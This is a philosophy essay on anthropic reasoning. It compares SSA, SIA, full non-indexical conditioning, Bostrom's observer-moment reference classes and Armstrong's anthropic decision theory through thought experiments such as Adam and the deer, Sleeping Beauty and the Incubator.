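God tosses a fair coin and creates one person in a red jacket on heads, or that person plus a million people in blue jackets on tails. Before you see your jacket, you should be about a million to one confident of tails under SIA, but only 50% confident under SSA. Once you see that your jacket is red, you should be 50% confident of tails under SIA, but a million to one confident of heads under SSA. Under SSA you should be just as confident of heads if God makes the red-jacketed person first and hasn't tossed the coin yet. SIA never justifies such extreme confidence for someone who knows that the toss is still to come and that nobody else will share their evidence. It does so only when the event may already have helped to bring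 you into existence.

The philosopher's certainty also depends on being certain of SIA. Someone who is 99% sure of SIA, and would otherwise think the two theories equally likely, should favour T2 by about 200 to 1 and still let the physicists run their experiment. A harder problem is that SIA favours infinite populations without limit. Adelstein accepts this and concludes that every possible person probably exists, which many people will find harder to believe than what SSA implies about Adam and the deer.

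### A machine that copies you

Adelstein writes that nobody can construct anything like Lazy Adam for SIA, but one variant of Save the Puppy comes close. In it, the boulder has a 1 in 1,000 chance of swerving. You set up a machine that will make a trillion copies of you if it does, each in a sealed white room, and then you walk into a sealed white room yourself.

Before you go in, only one person is in your position whatever the boulder does, so your credence in a swerve is 0.1%. Once you are inside, there is one person in your position if the boulder hit the puppy, and a trillion and one if it swerved, so the odds in favour of a swerve are now about a billion to one.

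This calculation counts observer-moments, which are short stretches of an observer's life, instead of whole observers. Sleeping Beauty's credences move the same way under SIA. She gives heads 1/2 on Sunday, 1/3 when she wakes during the experiment, and 1/2 again on Wednesday, after it ends. If the machine destroyed all but one of the people in the rooms before opening the doors, the survivor should likewise go back to expecting a dead puppy.

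This is less troubling than the SSA version because you never expect the machine to work when you are deciding whether to build it. Someone who follows SSA would pay for the button in Save the Puppy, but SIA gives you no reason to pay for the copying machine. Nearly everyone who becomes confident inside the rooms would also be right. Over a thousand runs, about 999 people would sit alone, wrongly convinced that the puppy was alive, while about a trillion would believe the same thing correctly. Unlike Joe, the person inside doesn't know which of the possible occupants he is, so Thomas's version of the Principal Principle doesn't require his credence to match the chance.

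This answers the charge of telekinesis, but some strangeness remains. Before you go in, you know that you will soon be almost certain of something you now think is almost certainly false. You might want to leave a note in every room saying that the puppy is dead. The note would correct your mistake in 999 runs out of 1,000, but it would mislead a trillion copies in the remaining run. Whether to write it seems to depend on whose beliefs you care about, which is awkward for a question about evidence.

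### Conditioning on everything you remember

Neal thinks SSA and SIA are both ad hoc, and that a single ordinary rule, full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), can replace them. Under FNC, you update on all your evidence, including every detail of your memories, except the indexical fact that the memories are yours. You therefore consider how probable it is on each hypothesis that *someone* exists with exactly these memories.

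Neal uses the rule against the Doomsday argument, and the same reasoning applies to Adam. Adam remembers being one of the first two people and making a plan about a deer. None of his descendants would have those memories, so two billion more people wouldn't make it more likely that someone has them. Adam's memories are therefore equally probable with or without the deer, and his credence that it will appear stays at 1 in 10,000.

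FNC usually agrees with SIA because a detailed set of memories is so improbable. If each of N observers has a tiny probability ε of having yours, the probability that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ ≈ Nε

which grows in proportion to N, as SIA's weights do. The presumptuous philosopher therefore still gets his trillion to one. But a probability can't rise above 1. Once a universe is large enough to make someone with your memories almost certain, FNC gives no further preference to larger ones, whereas SIA's preference continues to infinity. Neal estimates that there are about 10 to the power of 30 billion possible sets of human memories, so the two rules part company only in universes vastly larger than the part we can see.

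FNC and SIA can also disagree in the white rooms. If every copy has *exactly* the same experiences, someone with those experiences exists whether or not the boulder swerves, and FNC leaves the chance of a swerve at 1 in 1,000. If the experiences differ at all, each copy is another opportunity for your exact experiences to occur, and with enough random variation FNC gives the same billion-to-one odds as SIA. Neal makes the equivalent point about Sleeping Beauty, who might see a fly crawl up the wall on Monday and down it on Tuesday. He thinks perfectly identical experiences are arguably impossible. Even so, it is uncomfortable that the answer depends so much on such trivial differences.

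Infinite universes are a more serious difficulty for FNC, since many cosmologists think we live in one. In an infinite universe, someone with your exact memories would exist whichever theory was true, even one on which your measurements are badly wrong, so you couldn't use FNC to choose between theories. Neal sets such universes aside for most of his paper and warns against relying on intuitions about them. But one of the main reasons for adopting SSA was to let observations count as evidence in very large universes, and FNC can do this only if the universe isn't too large.

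## Changing the reference class or the decision rule

Responses other than SIA can also avoid the conclusion that Adam should expect his deer. His confidence depends on counting two billion possible descendants among the people he might have been, and Bostrom's own solution lets him leave them out. Another response keeps the ordinary chances and changes how Adam makes decisions.

### Sampling moments instead of people

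You can be unsure what time it is as well as who you are. In *Observation Selection Theory*, Bostrom imagines a Mr Amnesiac, the only observer who ever exists, who spends two hours in one room and then one hour in another. He can't remember how long he has been anywhere. It seems he should be 2/3 confident that he is in the first room, but SSA can't yield this answer because there is only one observer he could be. Bostrom therefore adopts the strong self-sampling assumption (SSSA), under which you reason as if your present observer-moment were a random draw from all the observer-moments in its reference class. The moments can be any length, provided they are the same length for everyone.

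He then adds detail to the Incubator. The machine tosses a fair coin in an otherwise empty world. On heads it creates one person with a black beard and one with a white beard, and on tails it creates only the one with a black beard. Each person spends an hour in the dark and then an hour with the lights on and a mirror. If each person has one observer-moment per hour, there are four observer-moments on heads and two on tails.

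Suppose all these moments belong to one class. On heads, one moment in four knows that it has a black beard, and on tails one in two does. Seeing a black beard is therefore twice as likely on tails, so your credence in heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The same kind of shift makes Adam expect the deer.

Suppose that moments when observers are in the dark form one class, moments when they know they have a black beard form another, and moments when they know they have a white beard form a third. If you see that you have a black beard, everyone in your class sees the same, whichever way the coin landed. You have learned nothing about the coin, so your credence in heads is 1/2.

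| Rule | Credence in heads in the dark | Credence in heads on seeing a black beard |
|---|---|---|
| SSSA with one shared class | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| SSSA with separate classes | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| SIA | 2/3 | 1/2 |

SIA also ends at 1/2, but only because it starts at 2/3. That starting value comes from giving larger populations more weight. Bostrom rejects this weighting and wants 1/2 in both columns.

The same move keeps Adam's credence that the deer will appear at 1 in 10,000. While he waits in his cave, his reference class contains only observer-moments spent waiting to find out about the deer, and none of his descendants will ever have such a moment. Joe's credence in a zero stays at 1/10 if his class leaves out the clones, and UN++ should still expect each burst with 90% confidence if its class leaves out the colonists.

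The exclusion has to be almost complete, though. If one in a thousand of Adam's descendants counted, and everyone contributed the same number of moments, the odds would still be about 100 to 1 in favour of the deer appearing. Even two descendants would double the ordinary odds. Bostrom suggests in *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, the last chapter of his book, that people in the far future may have minds too unlike ours to belong in our reference class, which would weaken the Doomsday argument. Adam can't say this about his grandchildren, so if they don't belong in his class, it has to be because they know what happened that morning.

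### The observation equation

Bostrom puts all of this into one formula. For a hypothesis h and evidence e,

P(h | e) = (1/γ) Σ P(w)/n

The sum runs over every possible observer-moment that has evidence e and for which h is true. For each one, w is its possible world, P(w) is that world's prior probability, and n is the number of moments in that world that belong to its reference class. The constant γ is the same sum over all possible moments with evidence e, whether or not h is true of them. In effect, you divide each world's probability equally among the moments in your class, then keep the shares of the moments that have your evidence.

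With one shared class, the black-bearded moment gets 1/2 ÷ 4 = 1/8 on heads and 1/2 ÷ 2 = 1/4 on tails, so the probability of heads is 1/3. With separate classes, it gets 1/2 on each, so the probability of heads is 1/2. The equation works with any choice of class.

Bostrom still has to explain why people shouldn't update when the lights come on. In the dark, everyone can work out that the probability of heads is 1/3 if their beard is black, and then they find out that it is black. Bostrom answers that more has changed than their knowledge of the beard. In the dark they also knew that "this moment" was one in which they didn't know their beard colour. That is no longer true, and "this moment" now refers to a different moment. Ordinary updating assumes that the only change is the new evidence, so it doesn't require them to adopt 1/3.

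He claims only that this removes an argument against letting the reference class vary, not that it shows the class must vary. His main positive reason for varying it is that a single class leads to the strange advice to Adam, Joe and UN++, and he admits that this reason isn't conclusive.

The class also can't be limited to moments that you couldn't tell apart from your own, though that would be the simplest choice. In *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, Bostrom (2002) imagines that God tosses a coin and creates three people either way. On heads, two have black beards and one has a white beard. On tails, one has a black beard and two have white beards. If you see that your beard is black, you should be 2/3 confident of heads. But if your class contains only people who see black beards, everyone in it sees what you see on either outcome, so your confidence in heads stays at 1/2. For the same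 reason, measuring the background radiation at 2.7 kelvin would no longer help you choose between theories of a very big universe.

The class only needs to be slightly wider to solve the cosmological problem. Genuine measurements cluster around the true temperature, whereas the illusions of freak observers are spread over many values. So even if the class includes only experiences very close to your own, a measurement of 2.7 will favour the theory on which that value is correct.

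Bostrom uses this to separate respectable applications of his theory from doubtful ones. The cosmological result holds for almost any reasonable reference class, whereas the results about Adam, Joe and UN++ need a very inclusive one. The Sleeping Beauty problem is a doubtful application because its answer depends on the class. When Beauty wakes, her credence in heads should be 1/2 if the class contains only such awakenings, 2/5 if it contains all her moments in Bostrom's version of the story, and close to 1/3 if it also contains a great many outsiders.

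### Objections to a varying class

One could object that Bostrom chose the classes to get the answers he wanted. He replies that a reference class is like a Bayesian prior, the credence you start with before seeing the evidence. Most Bayesians accept that reasonable people can have different priors, within limits, and that strong evidence will bring their beliefs together. Bostrom sees no reason to expect less freedom in beliefs about who you are and when you exist.

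This is a fair answer to the charge of subjectivity. But a prior represents how plausible you find a hypothesis, and it is much less clear what a reference class represents, since nobody thinks that people are really drawn from one. Bostrom ends the book by saying that the problem may contain "deep enigmas".

The comparison with priors doesn't help with the failure to update, which a bookmaker could exploit. In the dark, he sells each person a ticket for 67p that pays £1 on tails, and promises a refund if their beard turns out to be white. The price is fair, because tails has probability 2/3 given a black beard. When the lights come on, he offers people with black beards 50p for their tickets, which is also fair by their new credences. Those who sell lose 17p. To make everyone lose, he can add a side bet in the dark that pays each person about 4p if their beard is black and costs them 12.5p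 if it is white. This is also fair, since they are 3/4 confident that it is black. With both bets, each person loses 12.5p whatever their beard colour and the result of the toss.

Bostrom could say that bets between different observer-moments prove little when the moments have different information, but the person in the light has forgotten nothing. They can no longer truthfully think "I don't yet know my beard colour", and learning anything makes some thought of this kind false. Someone who reads a thermometer can no longer truthfully think "I haven't read it yet", but they should still update on the temperature. Bostrom needs a rule for when this loss matters. He requires the differences between classes to be relevant and non-arbitrary, but accepts that nobody may be able to define this exactly.

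The most damaging objection concerns cases where the number of people is the same either way. In the earlier jacket example, God creates one person in a red jacket and, if the coin lands tails, also creates a million people in blue. To stay at 1/2 after seeing that your jacket is red, you have to use a reference class that contains only people who know that their jackets are red. Suppose instead that God creates a million people however the coin lands. On heads they all get red jackets, and on tails one gets red and the rest get blue. Seeing red should then make you favour heads by about a million to one, for the same reason that a black beard favoured heads in the example with three people. But if you use the same reference class as before, you stay at 1/2.

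One idea Bostrom mentions, which might help, is that observer-moments may belong in the same reference class when they are applying the same rule to the same question. Someone who already knows the answer isn't applying any interesting rule. Of the people who have seen their jackets or beards, the class might then include only those who are still unsure about the coin. This gives the answers Bostrom wants in both beard examples, and a similar test would exclude Adam's descendants and Joe's clones.

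It fails for the million jackets, because a blue jacket proves tails, so people in blue drop out of the class and you stay at 1/2. It also makes your credence absurdly sensitive to small details. Suppose that on heads God gives just one of the million people a blue jacket. Blue no longer quite proves tails, so everyone in blue rejoins your class, and your credence in heads on seeing red rises from 1/2 to odds of nearly a million to one. Bostrom could still use one class for the original jackets and another for the million, since people know which experiment they are in, but it is hard to think of a reason to do so except that it gives the right answers.

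### Anthropic decision theory

Neal thinks the choice of reference class has no connection to factual beliefs and reflects, if anything, an ethical judgement. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, reaches a related view by asking what people should do instead of what they should believe. His anthropic decision theory (ADT) doesn't use SSA or SIA. It treats decisions as linked if the agents making them can prove they will come out the same way. You act as if you controlled all the decisions linked to yours, and maximise expected utility using the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds.

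What you do then depends on what you care about. Suppose a machine creates one person on heads and two identical people on tails, and offers each of them a coupon that pays £1 on tails. Whatever one of them decides, the other will decide too. A total utilitarian, who wants the largest sum of welfare, counts the profit on tails twice. An average utilitarian, who wants the highest welfare per person, counts it once. If the coupon costs £x, and money stands in for welfare, the expected gains are

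Total: ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x = 1 − 1.5x

Average: ½(1 − x) − ½x = ½ − x

The total and average utilitarians agree that the coin is fair, but the total utilitarian will pay up to 67p, like a selfish person who uses SIA and is 2/3 confident of tails. The average utilitarian will pay up to 50p, like a selfish person who uses SSA.

The population you average over works much like the reference class. If the average also includes a huge number of outsiders, a gain for two people raises it almost twice as much as a gain for one, and the average utilitarian starts paying the prices SIA implies. Similarly, SSA's answers in small cases approach SIA's as the reference class grows.

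Adam and Eve's decision works in the same way. Suppose sex is worth 1 unit of welfare to the couple and has an even chance of causing pregnancy, which would reduce their welfare by 1,000 units and lead to a billion descendants. Everyone's life is otherwise worth zero.

If Eve doesn't conceive, the couple share 1 unit between two people, an average of 0.5, which at a probability of 1/2 adds 0.25 to the expected average. If she does conceive, the net loss of 999 is spread over a billion people, which lowers the expected average by only about half a millionth. An average utilitarian couple should therefore go ahead, but a total utilitarian couple should abstain, since they would risk an expected loss of 500 for a gain of 1.

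The average utilitarians would go ahead as long as pregnancy was less than about 500 million times as bad as the sex was good. A couple who cared only about themselves and used SSA would have the same limit, because they would put the risk of pregnancy at about one in 500 million. The average utilitarians put the risk at 50%, but they accept it because a pregnancy would bring a billion people into the world, and its harm would be averaged over all of them.

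The total utilitarians' decision depends heavily on assuming that their descendants' lives are worth nothing. If each life were worth more than about a millionth of a unit, the couple should have sex and hope for a child. The average utilitarians wouldn't change their minds, provided everyone's life was equally good apart from the sex and the pregnancy.

Armstrong also considers a selfish Adam and Eve, who can choose between a coupon that pays them £1 if they have no descendants and one that pays them £1 if they have a trillion trillion. Their descendants don't face this decision, so the couple's choice isn't linked to anyone else's. With an even chance of pregnancy, the couple should value the coupons equally.

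This changes if everyone begins life as a rational baby who knows what the possible worlds are like but not which person they will be. The babies' decisions are linked, and each baby would value the first coupon about 5 × 10²³ times as highly as the second, because in the crowded world they would almost certainly turn out to be somebody else. If the babies can bind their future selves, Adam and Eve will keep trading at these odds after they learn who they are. They will seem to believe SSA when they are only keeping a commitment that made sense before they knew their identities. Armstrong adds that people who were never such babies might still choose to act as if they had been, because this would give them fair terms for trading with each other.

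UN++'s plan also makes sense for an average utilitarian. Suppose 100 billion people will ever live, and a burst would take one unit of welfare from each of the ten billion who are alive when it arrives. The average loss is 0.1. If the government multiplies the total number of people by 10,000, and the newcomers are otherwise as happy as everyone else, the average loss falls to 0.00001. The burst is as likely as before, and the same ten billion people suffer just as much. A total utilitarian would therefore see no benefit in the plan unless the new lives were worth creating for their own sake.

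Average utilitarians would get the same dilution if UN++ built the colonies whether or not the burst came, but under SSA the plan works only if building them depends on the burst.

ADT makes some of this behaviour easier to understand, but only if the people involved have very unusual values. Once he has made his plan, an average utilitarian Adam should be willing to stake about 100,000 units of his own welfare to win one if the deer appears, even though he believes he has a 99.99% chance of losing. This is because, if he loses, the loss will be averaged over a population that includes his two billion descendants. Few people who find SSA plausible care about averages in this way.

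ADT also doesn't directly specify what Adam should believe. Armstrong doesn't regard this as a gap, because he treats probabilities as tools for making decisions. Someone who uses SIA and takes responsibility only for their own share of a joint decision acts exactly like someone who uses SSA and takes responsibility for all of it. Armstrong finds it hard to see how their beliefs really differ if they never lead to different actions.

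That may be right for identical copies in identical rooms, but Adam has no copies. Suppose he cares only about his own dinner and was never one of Armstrong's rational babies. Under SSA, he should make his plan and wait in the cave for the deer, but under ADT he should go hunting, because the chance that a deer will come is still 1 in 10,000. He wants the same thing in both cases, so SSA and ADT can only disagree about whether a deer will come.
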